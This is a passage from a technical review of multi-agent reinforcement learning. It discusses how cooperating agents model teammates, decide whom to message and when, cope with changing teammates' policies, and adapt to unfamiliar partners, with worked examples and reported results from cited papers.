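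The receiver must also be able to interpret the message. The agents in IS, M2I2 and IntNet learned their codes together, so a partner trained separately could not decode the vectors they send. An agent that may meet such partners, or lose its connection, still needs its own teammate model.

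## Deciding whom to message and when

A message is worth sending when it would improve a teammate's choice by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of sending it. To judge this, the sender has to compare what the teammate would do with and without the message. A teammate model can predict both.

Staying silent requires an accurate model. In the load example, sending the persuasive message at a cost of 0.1 earns 0.9. If the teammate would lift unprompted with probability $p$, an agent that says nothing and lifts earns

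$$p - 0.5(1 - p) = 1.5p - 0.5,$$

which exceeds 0.9 only when $p$ is above 0.93. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time never justifies that much confidence, because when it predicts "lift", the teammate actually lifts only 63 per cent of the time. An agent with that model should send the message every time.

### The value of asking a question

Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamworks*, turned this principle into a formula for ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to cooperate with a partner it has never trained with. In their test task, a fetcher must bring a worker the right tool, but only the worker knows which workstation it is walking to. The fetcher can watch the worker's path until the destination becomes clear, or it can ask whether the destination is among certain stations. The value of a question $q$ is

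$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] - \sum_{r} \Pr(r)\, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid r],$$

where $r$ is a possible answer and the cost is what the pair will spend to finish the task, measured mainly in steps. The fetcher asks only if this value exceeds the cost of the question.

Suppose the worker is equally likely to be heading for either of two stations, whose tools lie in opposite directions. If the fetcher would otherwise wait three steps on average for the worker's path to reveal its goal, a question that takes one step saves two on average. If both tools are in the same toolbox, the fetcher can start walking there either way, so asking now doesn't help. A question can therefore help only while the worker's goal is unclear and the fetcher's best move depends on it.

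Macke and colleagues estimate how long a teammate's goal will stay unclear by calculating when a teammate on a random shortest route will first make a move that rules out the alternative. In one of their grids, the teammate is four columns from two possible goals, one row below the first and three rows above the second. A shortest route to the first goal takes four moves across and one up, and the upward move is equally likely to come at any of the five steps. The teammate therefore reveals this goal after three steps on average and five at worst. A teammate heading for the second goal reveals it after two steps on average. An agent that plans for the worst case would overestimate how much it gains by asking.

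Macke and colleagues tested the method on 100 random layouts with 50 workstations and five toolboxes. It did about as well as simpler rules for choosing questions when there was no penalty for naming more stations in a question, and much better than them as that penalty rose. The fetcher asked 23 per cent fewer questions when the penalty per station went from 0 to 0.5. These gains depend on the strong assumptions that both agents see everything and that the worker takes a shortest route and answers truthfully. Computing how long each pair of goals stays ambiguous took several hours per layout, although the fetcher can do this before the task begins.

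### Learning whom to ask: I2C

When agents have partial views and learned policies, they can rarely calculate the exact value of asking a teammate a question. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020) introduces I2C, a method that trains a small "prior network" to judge which teammates are worth asking. Agent $i$ feeds the network its own observation and the identity of a visible teammate $j$. If the output indicates that $j$ is worth asking, agent $i$ sends a request and agent $j$ replies with an encoding of its own observation.

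The training labels come from a centralised critic, which estimates the joint action value from every agent's observations $\mathbf{o}$ and actions. The influence of agent $j$ on agent $i$ is the KL divergence

$$\mathcal{I}_i^j = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(a_i \mid \mathbf{a}_{-i}, \mathbf{o})\,\|\,P(a_i \mid \mathbf{a}_{-ij}, \mathbf{o})\big).$$

In the first distribution, the actions of all the other agents are fixed. In the second, agent $j$'s action is left open. Both come from the critic:

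$$P(a_i \mid \mathbf{a}_{-i}, \mathbf{o}) = \frac{\exp(\lambda Q(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}, \mathbf{o}))}{\sum_{a_i'} \exp(\lambda Q(a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}, \mathbf{o}))}, \qquad P(a_i \mid \mathbf{a}_{-ij}, \mathbf{o}) = \sum_{a_j} P(a_i, a_j \mid \mathbf{a}_{-ij}, \mathbf{o}).$$

The temperature parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly the probabilities favour high-value actions. The joint probability on the right is the same kind of softmax, taken over all pairs of actions, one from each agent.

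Take a matching game that pays 1 if two agents choose the same side and 0 otherwise, with $\lambda = 1$. If agent $j$ has chosen left, agent $i$ chooses left with probability $e/(e + 1) = 0.731$. With agent $j$'s action left open, the probability is 0.5 by symmetry. The influence is

$$0.731 \ln\frac{0.731}{0.5} + 0.269 \ln\frac{0.269}{0.5} = 0.111.$$

If agent $j$'s action does not affect the reward, the two distributions are identical and the influence is 0. The influence is also 0 whenever the joint value is a sum of separate terms for the two agents, so I2C could not get useful labels from a VDN critic.

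The prior network is a classifier trained on labels of 1 where the influence reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is a percentile of the influences in the training data. A threshold at the 70th percentile labels the top 30 per cent of cases as worth a request. A percentile is sensible because the influence values depend heavily on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, the value used in the experiments, the influence in the matching game is 0.693 instead of 0.111.

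The critic measures the influence of agent $j$'s action, but agent $j$ replies with its observation, because agents that waited for each other's actions could wait forever. To reduce this mismatch, Ding and colleagues add a penalty that pulls agent $i$'s policy towards the action distribution it would have if it knew the others' actions. This trains the agent to infer a teammate's action from the teammate's observation.

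#### Results in navigation and traffic

In the navigation test, seven agents had 40 steps to spread out over seven landmarks without colliding. Each saw only the three nearest agents and landmarks. Ding and colleagues compared I2C with versions that differed only in how agents chose whom to ask, and with MADDPG, which uses no messages.

| Method | Reward | Landmarks occupied |
|---|---|---|
| I2C | −0.73 | 6.13 |
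| I2C without the added penalty | −0.77 | 5.85 |
| Always asking every visible agent | −1.08 | 4.69 |
| MADDPG | −1.26 | 4.25 |
| Asking at random, about as often as I2C | −1.30 | 4.79 |

The random version used about as many messages as I2C and did far worse, so the benefit comes from choosing the right teammates at the right times. Ding and colleagues also conclude that useless messages can do harm, because the random version scored below MADDPG. The evidence for this is thin because the two rewards are close, the random version's reward varied widely between test runs, and its agents occupied slightly more landmarks than MADDPG's. The absolute scores also need careful interpretation, since Wang and colleagues obtained a much lower score for I2C on their own version of the task.

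At the start of an episode, agents asked more than 80 per cent of the teammates they could see. By the end they asked only about 10 per cent, because they had settled on landmarks and no longer affected one another's choices much. In a predator-prey task, where predators had to keep coordinating to surround fast prey, agents asked about 48 per cent on average. I2C's lead over asking everyone was also smaller in that task, where it scored −0.83 against −0.88.

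For traffic junction, Ding and colleagues added I2C to TarMAC, in which cars broadcast to everyone. The label measured how much the received messages changed a car's action distribution, and the network decided only whether a car should request messages from all the others. In the harder version, with up to 20 cars and four junctions, the cars avoided collisions in 92.17 per cent of episodes, compared with 89.24 per cent for TarMAC alone and 48.10 per cent without messages. They also communicated nearly 37 per cent less than with TarMAC alone. They requested messages mostly as they approached a junction and seldom just after crossing one. Each car saw only the square it was on, so it could judge when messages would matter from its position and route alone.

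#### Where influence and value differ

Influence measures how far a teammate's action would shift an agent's choice, not how much reward the information would bring. With $\lambda = 10$, the influence in the matching game is already close to its maximum for two equally likely actions. Raising the prize from 1 to 100 would barely change the influence, but the agent would lose a hundred times as much reward by not knowing its teammate's action.

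The comparison also starts from an unrealistic baseline. When the critic leaves agent $j$'s action open, it weights the pairs of actions by their value, as if the two agents were choosing together. In the load example with $\lambda = 1$, this gives the first agent a 62 per cent chance of lifting when it knows nothing about its teammate. The influence is then 0.025 if the teammate lifts and 0.124 if it waits, which ranks the two cases in the wrong order. An uninformed first agent does best by waiting, so learning that the teammate is waiting changes nothing, while learning that it is lifting raises the reward from 0 to 1.

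The error is harmless in this example because the first agent's view is the same in both cases, so the prior network must give the same output for both. In tasks where the agent can partly tell such cases apart, the network could learn to ask at the wrong times. Comparing an agent's real decisions with and without the information would avoid the problem.

I2C also limits an agent to asking teammates it can see, though a teammate out of view may have more of the information the agent lacks. In *HiComm* (2026), the receiver also starts the exchange, but it chooses a teammate based on what it needs to know. The receiver picks a group of things to ask about, then the teammate to ask. That teammate picks one item in the group from its own observation and returns only the details of that item.

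### Cutting links that leave the receiver's goal unchanged

ToM2C, the method in which sensors send teammates their inferred goals, bases its labels on the receiver's own decisions. Each sender chooses its recipients with a network that reads its teammate model's outputs. Reinforcement learning alone tended to leave nearly every link in place, even with a penalty that favoured fewer links, so Wang and colleagues added a further training step:

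1. The algorithm computes the receiver's probabilities for its goals twice, once with all its incoming messages and once with none.
2. It measures the KL divergence between the two.
3. If the divergence is below a threshold, it labels every link into that receiver "cut". Otherwise it labels them all "retain".
4. The senders' networks learn to predict these labels from what each sender knows.

In the surveillance task, this reduced the average number of links in use from 9.39 to 6.03 out of 12. In navigation with seven agents, the average fell from all 42 links to 22.48. I2C used fewer links in navigation, 14.21, but its messages contain whole observations, so it sent 511 numbers compared with 67 for ToM2C.

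The labels are coarse because the test removes all of a receiver's messages together. Suppose three sensors message a fourth, and only one of the messages changes its goal. The algorithm labels all three links "retain", including the two that made no difference. If two messages push the receiver in opposite directions and cancel, it labels both links "cut", although either message alone would have mattered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are sometimes noisy. Removing one message at a time would give each link its own label but require more computation.

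Changing a receiver's goal also does not always help. If a mistaken sender causes a receiver to abandon a good choice, the divergence is large, so the rule keeps the link.

### MAIC's attention weights and cut-off

MAIC does not measure the effect of its messages when choosing recipients. It uses the attention weights that already scale each incentive message. Left alone, these weights can stay nearly equal, so Yuan and colleagues add a penalty on their entropy:

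$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}.$$

The penalty is largest when a sender spreads its weight evenly and 0 when it puts all its weight on one teammate. With three teammates, equal weights give an entropy of 1.10. In the foraging game, Agent 4's weights are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.20, which give an entropy of 0.82.

A sender can then drop its message to teammate $j$ whenever

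$$\alpha_{ij} < \frac{\delta}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $\delta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With four agents, the choice of $\delta$ has the following effect on agent 4.

| $\delta$ | Cut-off | Weights that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.11, 0.69 and 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.69 and 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

At the strictest setting, agent 4 messages only agent 2. When all four agents follow the rule at that moment, each messages one teammate, so four of the twelve links remain.

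The rule helps an agent decide whom to message but not whether to send anything. A sender's weights across its $n - 1$ teammates add up to 1, so the largest is at least $1/(n-1)$. This is above the cut-off, so every sender keeps at least one link. In the foraging game, one of the four surviving links belongs to the distant agent 1, whose advice had little basis. Equal weights would all survive too, so the cut-off removes no links unless training has made the weights unequal.

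The entropy penalty also favours a single recipient regardless of the task. If a sender has useful advice for three teammates, it must withhold some of it or incur a higher penalty. The weight on the penalty determines how much reward the team gives up for fewer messages.

#### The pruning test

Yuan and colleagues tested how many messages a trained team could lose on the SMAC map MMM2. They removed the smallest messages first and measured win rates over 1,000 battles and five seeds. The table gives some of the results in per cent. The VBC method uses its own rule to decide which messages to send.

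| Messages removed | MAIC | TMC | NDQ | VBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 59.8 |
| 30 | 96.4 | 83.1 | 27.5 | 59.4 |
| 80 | 97.1 | 79.5 | 19.4 | 58.9 |
| 90 | 96.5 | 78.7 | 7.5 | 57.8 |

MAIC performed almost as well when the smallest 90% of its messages were removed. NDQ's performance collapsed in the same test, probably because its messages are inputs to the receiver's network, which then received inputs unlike those it was trained on. Removing MAIC's smallest messages changes the receiver's action values very little, so removing messages at random would have been a harder test. The test also provides little evidence about the cut-off on attention weights, because it ranks messages by size.

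The results stop at 90 per cent of messages removed, so they can't show how much the trained team needs messages. The remaining tenth may carry all the important advice, or the receivers' own action values may have become good enough during training to win without any messages. The earlier ablation doesn't settle this, because it trained a team without the teammate model from the start and still let that team broadcast.

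*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) includes the missing kind of test, though for a different method. Its agents, which each control some of the joints of a simulated robot, optimised their policies with messages and then acted without any. Reward fell from 2,527 to 982 on the HalfCheetah robot. It did not fall on one version of the Ant robot, and on another it fell by 19 per cent, which was within the variation between runs. A team that trains with messages may therefore depend on them heavily or hardly at all, and the only way to find out is to remove every message. Even this test does not show whether the task requires communication, because agents that never had messages might have learned another way to succeed.

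### Estimating the value of each message

Several methods from 2026 estimate what a message does to the team's reward, which brings them closer to the value formula than a KL divergence or an attention weight. Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026), in *SCoUT*, train each agent to make separate decisions about its action, whether to send a message, and to whom. To judge a message from agent $i$ to agent $j$, a centralised critic estimates the receiver's future reward with all its messages and again with only this one removed:

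$$\Delta_{ij} = V_j(\text{all messages}) - V_j(\text{all messages except } i\text{'s}).$$

A positive difference encourages agent $i$ to send such messages to that teammate, and a negative one discourages it. Unlike ToM2C's labels, the difference distinguishes between messages to the same receiver and between good and bad changes. But it can undervalue duplicate messages. If two agents send the same vital warning, removing either one changes nothing, so neither agent gets credit, even though the receiver needs one of the warnings.

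SCoUT also sorts agents into loose groups every few steps and makes each agent more likely to message others in similar groups. Vora and colleagues designed this for teams of hundreds of agents, where choosing among all possible recipients at every step makes learning hard.

#### When more information makes the receiver worse

A trained policy may act worse after receiving a message that is old or contradicts another one, unlike an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore extra information. *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* (Dehghani, Lübke and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows each piece of information to have a negative value for a particular receiver. In the paper's simulated road junction, a roadside unit holds eight to ten pieces of information about three hazards and decides which to send to each of four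 receivers, whose policies are fixed.

The unit uses a "shadow receiver", a teammate model that predicts how much a given selection of message pieces will improve the receiver's reward. Its training data comes from random trials in which the receiver gets only some of the pieces before it acts. Trained this way, the model correctly identified whether a piece helped or harmed in 68.4 per cent of cases where the effect was more than negligible. When Dehghani and colleagues instead chose which pieces to omit after the receiver had acted on the full message, accuracy was 50.3 per cent, no better than chance. Ordinary records of a team that always sends full messages are therefore poor data for learning what each piece is worth.

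Even with this modest accuracy, choosing separately for each receiver worked better than using one ranking for all of them or choosing at random. Compared with sending nothing, sending everything improved the reward by 0.374 on average, while the best possible selection, found by exhaustive search, improved it by 0.465. The difference is the harm done by surplus information, and the learned model may not recover all of it. The estimates also hold only while the receivers' policies stay the same.

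#### How accurate the value has to be

Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams*, tested directly whether a teammate model improves these decisions. In their simulations, teams of usually six agents search a grid for survivors over a weak radio link. A base station regularly broadcasts everything the team has reported, $K$, so each sender knows what its teammates have been told. The sender models teammate $j$ as a planner that usually, but not always, picks the best target, and values a message $m$ as

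$$V(m) = \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi_j(\cdot \mid K, m)}[U_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_j(\cdot \mid K)}[U_j] \right),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the predicted choice of target and $U_j$ is how good that choice is according to the sender's own, better-informed beliefs. An announcement that the sender will rescue a certain survivor is valuable if a teammate would otherwise have gone to the same place.

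The agent sends the message only if its value exceeds the expected penalty for the radio capacity needed to deliver it. If a message occupies 18 units of capacity and gets through 60 per cent of the time, a successful delivery takes 30 units on average. At a penalty of 0.001 per unit, the message's value must exceed 0.03. The best fixed schedules Rezazadeh and colleagues could construct needed 1.2 to 8.5 times as much radio capacity as teams using this rule to meet the same targets.

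The teammate model contributed little to that saving. At equal radio use, ranking messages with the model worked better in seven of ten comparisons than ranking them by how far they would shift the team's shared beliefs. But it beat two much cruder measures, message length and the age of the contents, in only one of fifteen comparisons, and that one result could easily be chance. In a sample of 914 decisions, a single message changed a teammate's next target only 6 to 12 per cent of the time, and such changes sometimes slowed the mission.

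Errors in a message's estimated value affect the decision to send it only when that value is close to the point where sending becomes worthwhile. Only 21 per cent of the candidate messages were within a factor of 2.7 of that point, and 38 per cent had no value under the teammate model. The savings therefore persisted in most settings even when the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of seven. Randomly shuffling the values between messages still saved capacity in the rescue task, but used more capacity than the fixed schedule in the standard search task. A rough ranking of messages was enough here, partly because a broadcast already told every sender what its teammates knew. Without that broadcast, the sender would also have to infer what its teammates knew, and a teammate model could contribute more.

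## When teammates keep changing

A teammate model learns from records of what teammates did. During training, the teammates are learning too, so many of those records come from policies they no longer follow. Because an agent acts on its model's predictions, updating the model also changes the agent's behaviour. Its teammates then adapt to the new behaviour, which makes the model out of date again.

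### How stale data misleads the model

Suppose that in a certain situation a teammate's chance of lifting rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.9 while the replay buffer filled. If nothing in the model's input reveals how old a record is, the best fit to the whole buffer is the average, 0.55. The KL divergence between the teammate's present behaviour and this prediction is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.55} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.45} = 0.29$$

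nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An error of this size can be expensive. In the climbing game, an agent should play A once its teammate's chance of playing A passes 0.61. At a true chance of 0.9, A earns 8.4 on average, but an agent whose model outputs 0.55 plays C and earns 0.25.

The training logs can hide the problem:

| | Whole buffer | Latest episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.62 |
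| Cross-entropy of the true action frequency | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Model's accuracy | 55% | 90% |

The model scores better on the latest episodes than on its training data because the teammate has become more predictable. The problem shows in the gap between the first two rows, which is 0 on the buffer and 0.29 on the latest episodes. A designer should therefore compare the model with a frequency predictor fitted to recent play. If the teammate's chance of lifting had instead fallen from 0.9 to 0.2, the model's loss on the latest episodes would have been 0.76, making the problem easy to see.

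### Keeping the data current

The simplest remedy is to train only on recent play. In the example, the gap falls from 0.29 to 0.09 if the model trains on the latest half of the buffer, and to 0.006 if it trains on the latest tenth. However, this makes the training set smaller and less varied. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes early projects that discarded old records or used no buffer.

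In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) compared learning with and without a replay buffer in teams of three and five StarCraft marines, each learning its own action values. Agents without a buffer did worse in every comparison, even though the ordinary buffer contained outdated records. A short buffer may do less harm to a teammate model than to these agents, because the model learns to predict recorded actions rather than its own earlier estimates.

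Another option is to keep the old records but weight each by how likely the teammate would be to take the same action today:

$$w = \frac{\pi_j^{\text{now}}(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_j^{\text{then}}(a_j \mid h_j)}.$$

In the oldest records, lifting gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and waiting gets 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. With these weights, the buffer yields the correct prediction of 0.9. Weighting also adds noise, because a few records can carry most of the weight. Foerster and colleagues weighted value updates, which requires multiplying the ratios of all the other agents, so four teammates like this one could produce a weight of 4.5⁴ ≈ 410.

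They limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2. The upper limit does little harm in the example, where the model would still learn 0.89. In their experiments, however, most weights became tiny once the agents had nearly stopped exploring. Weighting helped only slightly, and only for agents without memory.

When the designer controls the whole team, the algorithm can replace the stale labels. In *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019) feed each stored observation to the teammate's current policy and use its output as the label. In the example, every record would then have the correct label, without any weights. However, the observations still come from old play, and the method needs access to the teammate's policy.

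Foerster and colleagues also tried adding a *fingerprint* to each observation: the training iteration and exploration rate at the time. This lets the network learn different values for different stages of training. Fingerprints greatly improved agents without memory. They helped recurrent agents less, and not at all in the three-marine battles, because an agent that remembers its teammates acting at random can already tell that a record is old.

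A fingerprint would let a teammate model learn to predict 0.2 for the oldest records and 0.9 for the newest. But agents always act with the latest fingerprint, which is at the edge of the data. Once the policies settle, the model also has to learn that many different fingerprints correspond to the same policies.

### Taking turns to learn

The designer must also decide when to update the model. In MADDPG, each approximate policy takes one training step on the latest samples before each value update. A single step leaves the model slightly behind the teammate. If each step removes 5 per cent of the error and the teammate's probability of choosing an action moves by 0.001 between steps, the model settles about 0.02 behind. If the probability moves by 0.01, the lag is about 0.2. The samples have to be recent, because frequent steps on the whole buffer would only bring the model to 0.55 sooner.

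ToM2C trains the teammate model and the policy at different times. Wang and colleagues freeze the model for five policy updates, collect data in the meantime, and then train the model on that data. The policy takes the model's output as input, and they expected that training both at once would let the two influence each other in a nested loop. Freezing the model keeps the meaning of that input fixed while the policy learns, but the predictions can be five policy updates out of date. Wang and colleagues did not compare this schedule with simultaneous training, so its benefit is unknown.

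Alternating between model updates and policy updates slows the loop but does not end it. In the matching game, two agents that correctly predict a mismatch can both switch sides in the next policy phase and still mismatch. The same thing can happen again after the next model update. Changing only one agent's policy at a time would end the loop, and small or uneven policy updates might also end it.

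With an alternating schedule, the logged prediction loss should jump after each policy phase and fall after each model phase. If the jumps keep growing, the policies are probably changing too fast for the model, and the designer can shorten the policy phase.

### Training agents to be predictable

Roy and colleagues also train agents to act in ways their teammates can predict. They start with a toy game in which two agents act as the two wheels of a vehicle, which moves only if both choose the same direction. The pair learned much faster when the second agent chose whether to agree with the first instead of choosing a direction. Disagreeing had a certain outcome, because the vehicle stayed still whichever direction the first agent chose.

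Roy and colleagues built that link by hand. Their first method for learning something similar, TeamReg, gives each policy network extra outputs that predict the teammates' actions from the agent's own observation. Agent $i$ maximises

$$J_i = J_i^{\text{reward}} - \lambda_1 \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}\left\|\mu_j(o_j) - \hat{\mu}_{ij}(o_i)\right\|^2 - \lambda_2 \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}\left\|\mu_i(o_i) - \hat{\mu}_{ji}(o_j)\right\|^2,$$

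where $\mu_j(o_j)$ is teammate $j$'s action and $\hat{\mu}_{ij}(o_i)$ is agent $i$'s prediction of it. The first penalty trains the agent to predict its teammates. The second trains it to do what they predict, which should also slow the loop, because it pulls each policy towards what the teammates already expect.

Penalising prediction error makes agents less flexible, because an agent that acts on something only it can see is hard to predict. In the earlier example, where the load is equally likely to be free or stuck, suppose only one agent can tell which it is. Lifting only free loads earns 0.5 on average, and always lifting earns 0.25. With lifting coded as 1 and waiting as 0, the teammate's best prediction of the first policy has a squared error of 0.25, while it can predict the second perfectly. Once $\lambda_2$ exceeds 1, the training objective favours lifting every time, so the agent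 stops using its observation of the load.

CoachReg, the second method, lets agents vary their behaviour as long as they do so together. Each agent uses its own observation to pick one of four masks, and each mask selects a sub-policy by switching on a different quarter of the units in the first layer of the agent's policy network. During training, a "coach" network that sees all the observations picks one mask for the whole team. The agents learn to pick the same mask themselves and to act well under it, while the coach learns to pick masks that lead to high rewards and that the agents can predict. After training, the agents act without the coach.

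#### Results

Roy and colleagues added both methods to MADDPG and tested them on four tasks with sparse rewards:

- **Spread:** three agents cover three landmarks.
- **Bounce:** two agents joined by a spring deflect a falling ball towards a target.
- **Compromise:** two agents joined by a spring each have their own landmark and their own reward.
- **Chase:** two predators trap a faster prey.

The table gives mean returns and standard errors over ten training runs. "Prediction only" is TeamReg with $\lambda_2 = 0$, and "masks only" is CoachReg without the coach.

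| Task | MADDPG | Prediction only | TeamReg | Masks only | CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 159 ± 6 | 183 ± 10 | 216 ± 12 | 221 ± 11 | 210 ± 12 |
| Bounce | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 5.8 ± 1.3 | 3.7 ± 1.1 | 7.4 ± 1.2 |
| Compromise | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 12.9 ± 0.9 | 8.8 ± 0.9 | 18.4 ± 1.3 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Chase | 834 ± 80 | 946 ± 69 | 917 ± 90 | 722 ± 82 | 949 ± 54 |

The best evidence that predictability helps comes from Spread, where learning to predict teammates added 24 points and learning to be predictable added another 33. But the masks alone did just as well, so agents could also succeed at Spread without learning either. TeamReg's lead in Bounce is small enough to be noise, and on Chase it did no better than prediction alone.

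TeamReg did worst on Compromise. Often one agent became docile and the other dragged it from landmark to landmark. When the docile agent discovered its own goal and began to pull against the other, the average return fell. All the runs with a very large imbalance between agents had a high $\lambda_2$. The agents in Compromise have separate rewards, so it is not a true team task, but it shows how an agent can become predictable by giving up its own part of the work. CoachReg had its clearest success on the same task.

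In a football drill with three attackers, a defender and a goalkeeper, CoachReg had an average return of 0.088. TeamReg averaged 0.006 and MADDPG 0.004, so neither learned to score reliably.

Roy and colleagues also tracked the prediction error on Spread. It was highest for plain MADDPG and lowest for TeamReg, but it rose after about 8,000 episodes, just as the agents began to master the task. They explain that the reward had by then become stronger relative to the penalties. A rising prediction loss may therefore mean either that the model is failing or that teammates have started to respond to information that is not in the model's input.

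### Predictors built for fixed teammates

Many teammate models avoid nonstationarity by assuming that teammates' policies never change. Wu and colleagues point out that LIAM and OMG, the sub-goal method of Yu and colleagues, each train one learner among fixed teammates, and argue that this limits what the team can achieve because the other agents can't improve.

OMG performed poorly when every agent in a StarCraft team learned with it. The researchers who ran the test blame this on each agent modelling its teammates independently, which missed how the agents' choices fitted together. OMG's sub-goal labels may also have contributed. OMG picks each sub-goal using the learner's own value estimates, so when every agent is learning, the labels shift along with the behaviour they describe. The test doesn't separate these causes, and it used OMG outside the setting it was designed for.

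### A specialist for each kind of partner

After training, the team's policies stop changing, but an agent may still meet a partner it has never seen. A common way to prepare for this is to train one agent with a varied pool of partners. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that such an agent tends to learn a single compromise policy that works moderately well with all of them. Their method, TBS, trains several specialists and chooses among them during play.

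They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The method has four steps:

1. **Build a pool.** Ten pairs of agents learn the game with different random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate, so they develop different habits.
2. **Group the pairs.** The similarity of pairs $A$ and $B$ is the reward they earn after exchanging partners, divided by the reward they earn with their own. If each pair earns 200 alone and the two mixed pairs earn 150 and 130, the similarity is 280/400 = 0.7. A clustering algorithm uses these scores to form groups and chooses how many there should be.
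3. **Train the specialists.** One policy learns to work with each group. A separate teammate model for each group learns to predict the partner's next high-level action, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. One further model learns from all the groups together.
4. **Choose during play.** At every step, the agent adds up the KL divergence between each group's predictions and those of the general model. It then uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total.

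The last step relies on the general model to infer the partner's habits from the agent's own observations, and never directly compares a group's predictions with what the partner did. If the general model infers an unusual partner's habits incorrectly, the agent will choose the wrong specialist.

With ten unseen partners, TBS matched or beat the single compromise policy on six of seven kitchen layouts when agents could see everything, and on all seven when they could not. It also had the highest average among the practical methods in both settings. Removing either the grouping or the selection lowered the reward. On the hardest layout, Ni and colleagues varied the pool from 5 to 75 agents. Both approaches improved as the pool grew, but TBS improved more.

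Versions that predicted from a set of 44, 11 or 6 high-level actions scored about the same as one that predicted button presses, although more detailed high-level actions did slightly better. A rival method that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule chose the same action as the partner's original teammate more often, but scored lower on average. The unseen partners were trained the same way as those in the pool, with new random bonuses, so the test covers unfamiliar habits but not unfamiliar kinds of agent.

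Other recent methods begin by observing the teammate. *ReCollab* (2025) plays a default policy for the first 20 of 400 steps, then switches to one that suits the type of partner predicted by a language model. In *ToMCAT* (2025), agents that normally receive records of a teammate's past play had to model an unknown teammate from the first 100 steps. They did worse than they did with such records, and the paper suggests training them with varying amounts of past data, including none.

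### Partners that change during play

An agent that adds up all its evidence about a partner is slow to notice a change. Suppose a partner switches strategy at step 200 of a 400-step episode, and every step provides equally strong evidence. With TBS, the new evidence would not outweigh the old before the episode ended. If TBS used only the latest 50 steps, it would switch after about 25. Ni and colleagues found that longer windows generally earned more, but the partners in their experiments kept the same policy throughout.

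*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) handles partners that change strategy with a rule called fixed share. After each update, the rule moves a small part of the agent's belief back to the alternative strategies, so that belief in any of them never falls close to zero. Suppose there are two strategies, each step's evidence favours the true one by two to one, and the rule spreads 2 per cent of the belief evenly at each step. The agent will then recognise a switch in about six steps, however long the partner has followed the first strategy. However, the agent never becomes completely certain about a partner that doesn't change.

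An agent can also learn to handle changes without an explicit partner model. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained agents with memory alongside partners whose speed at two kitchen tasks could change once per episode. In the test, the partner's strengths swapped halfway through 600 steps. The rate of soup deliveries recovered on all three layouts, and the agent directed the partner towards the task it was now better at. The agent's internal state also shifted to match its states with partners that had the new strengths from the start.

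Agents could warn one another when their predictions fail. In *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), warehouse robots sent one another an encoding of the difference between what they expected to see and what they saw. After brief retraining in a warehouse with extra delivery points, robots that sent this encoding along with ordinary learned messages delivered 2.29 shelves per episode, compared with 2.04 for robots that sent no messages. Sending the encoding alone brought no gain. The test changed the warehouse, not the teammates, so it is still unknown whether the encoding helps agents detect a new partner.

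### Partners unlike those in training

Adaptation is much harder when the new partner is a different kind of player from those the agent trained with. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sequence models, which read a long record of past play and are meant to adapt from it without further training. The models learned from play with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning. They then played with partners that followed four kinds of hand-written rules, in a version of Overcooked where each cook sees only part of the kitchen.

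Algorithm Distillation (AD) learns by imitating records of agents that improve over time. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict the best action from past play, and a version of AMAGO learns to maximise reward. The table gives their average returns.

| Test | AD | DPT | AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar layouts | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new layouts | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

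Even these returns came mostly from the partners. The most capable kind of partner could finish the task alone, and on most familiar layouts it earned almost 40 with any teammate, including one acting at random. With the kind that contributed least, AD and DPT usually earned nothing. On one layout, AD earned −18.0 and DPT earned −23.4, while random actions earned 0.

Returns stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner, so the models were not learning from experience. Larger models did only modestly better. Longer records helped in a few settings but did not change the overall result.

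*CooT* (2025) found the opposite for a similar type of model. The model improved over its first 15 episodes with unseen partners on five Overcooked layouts and then kept its gains. Its partners differed in their preferences, such as avoiding dishes, while the partners in Jing and colleagues' test followed hand-written rules quite unlike the trained policies. This may explain much of the difference in results, although the two tests also used different versions of the game.

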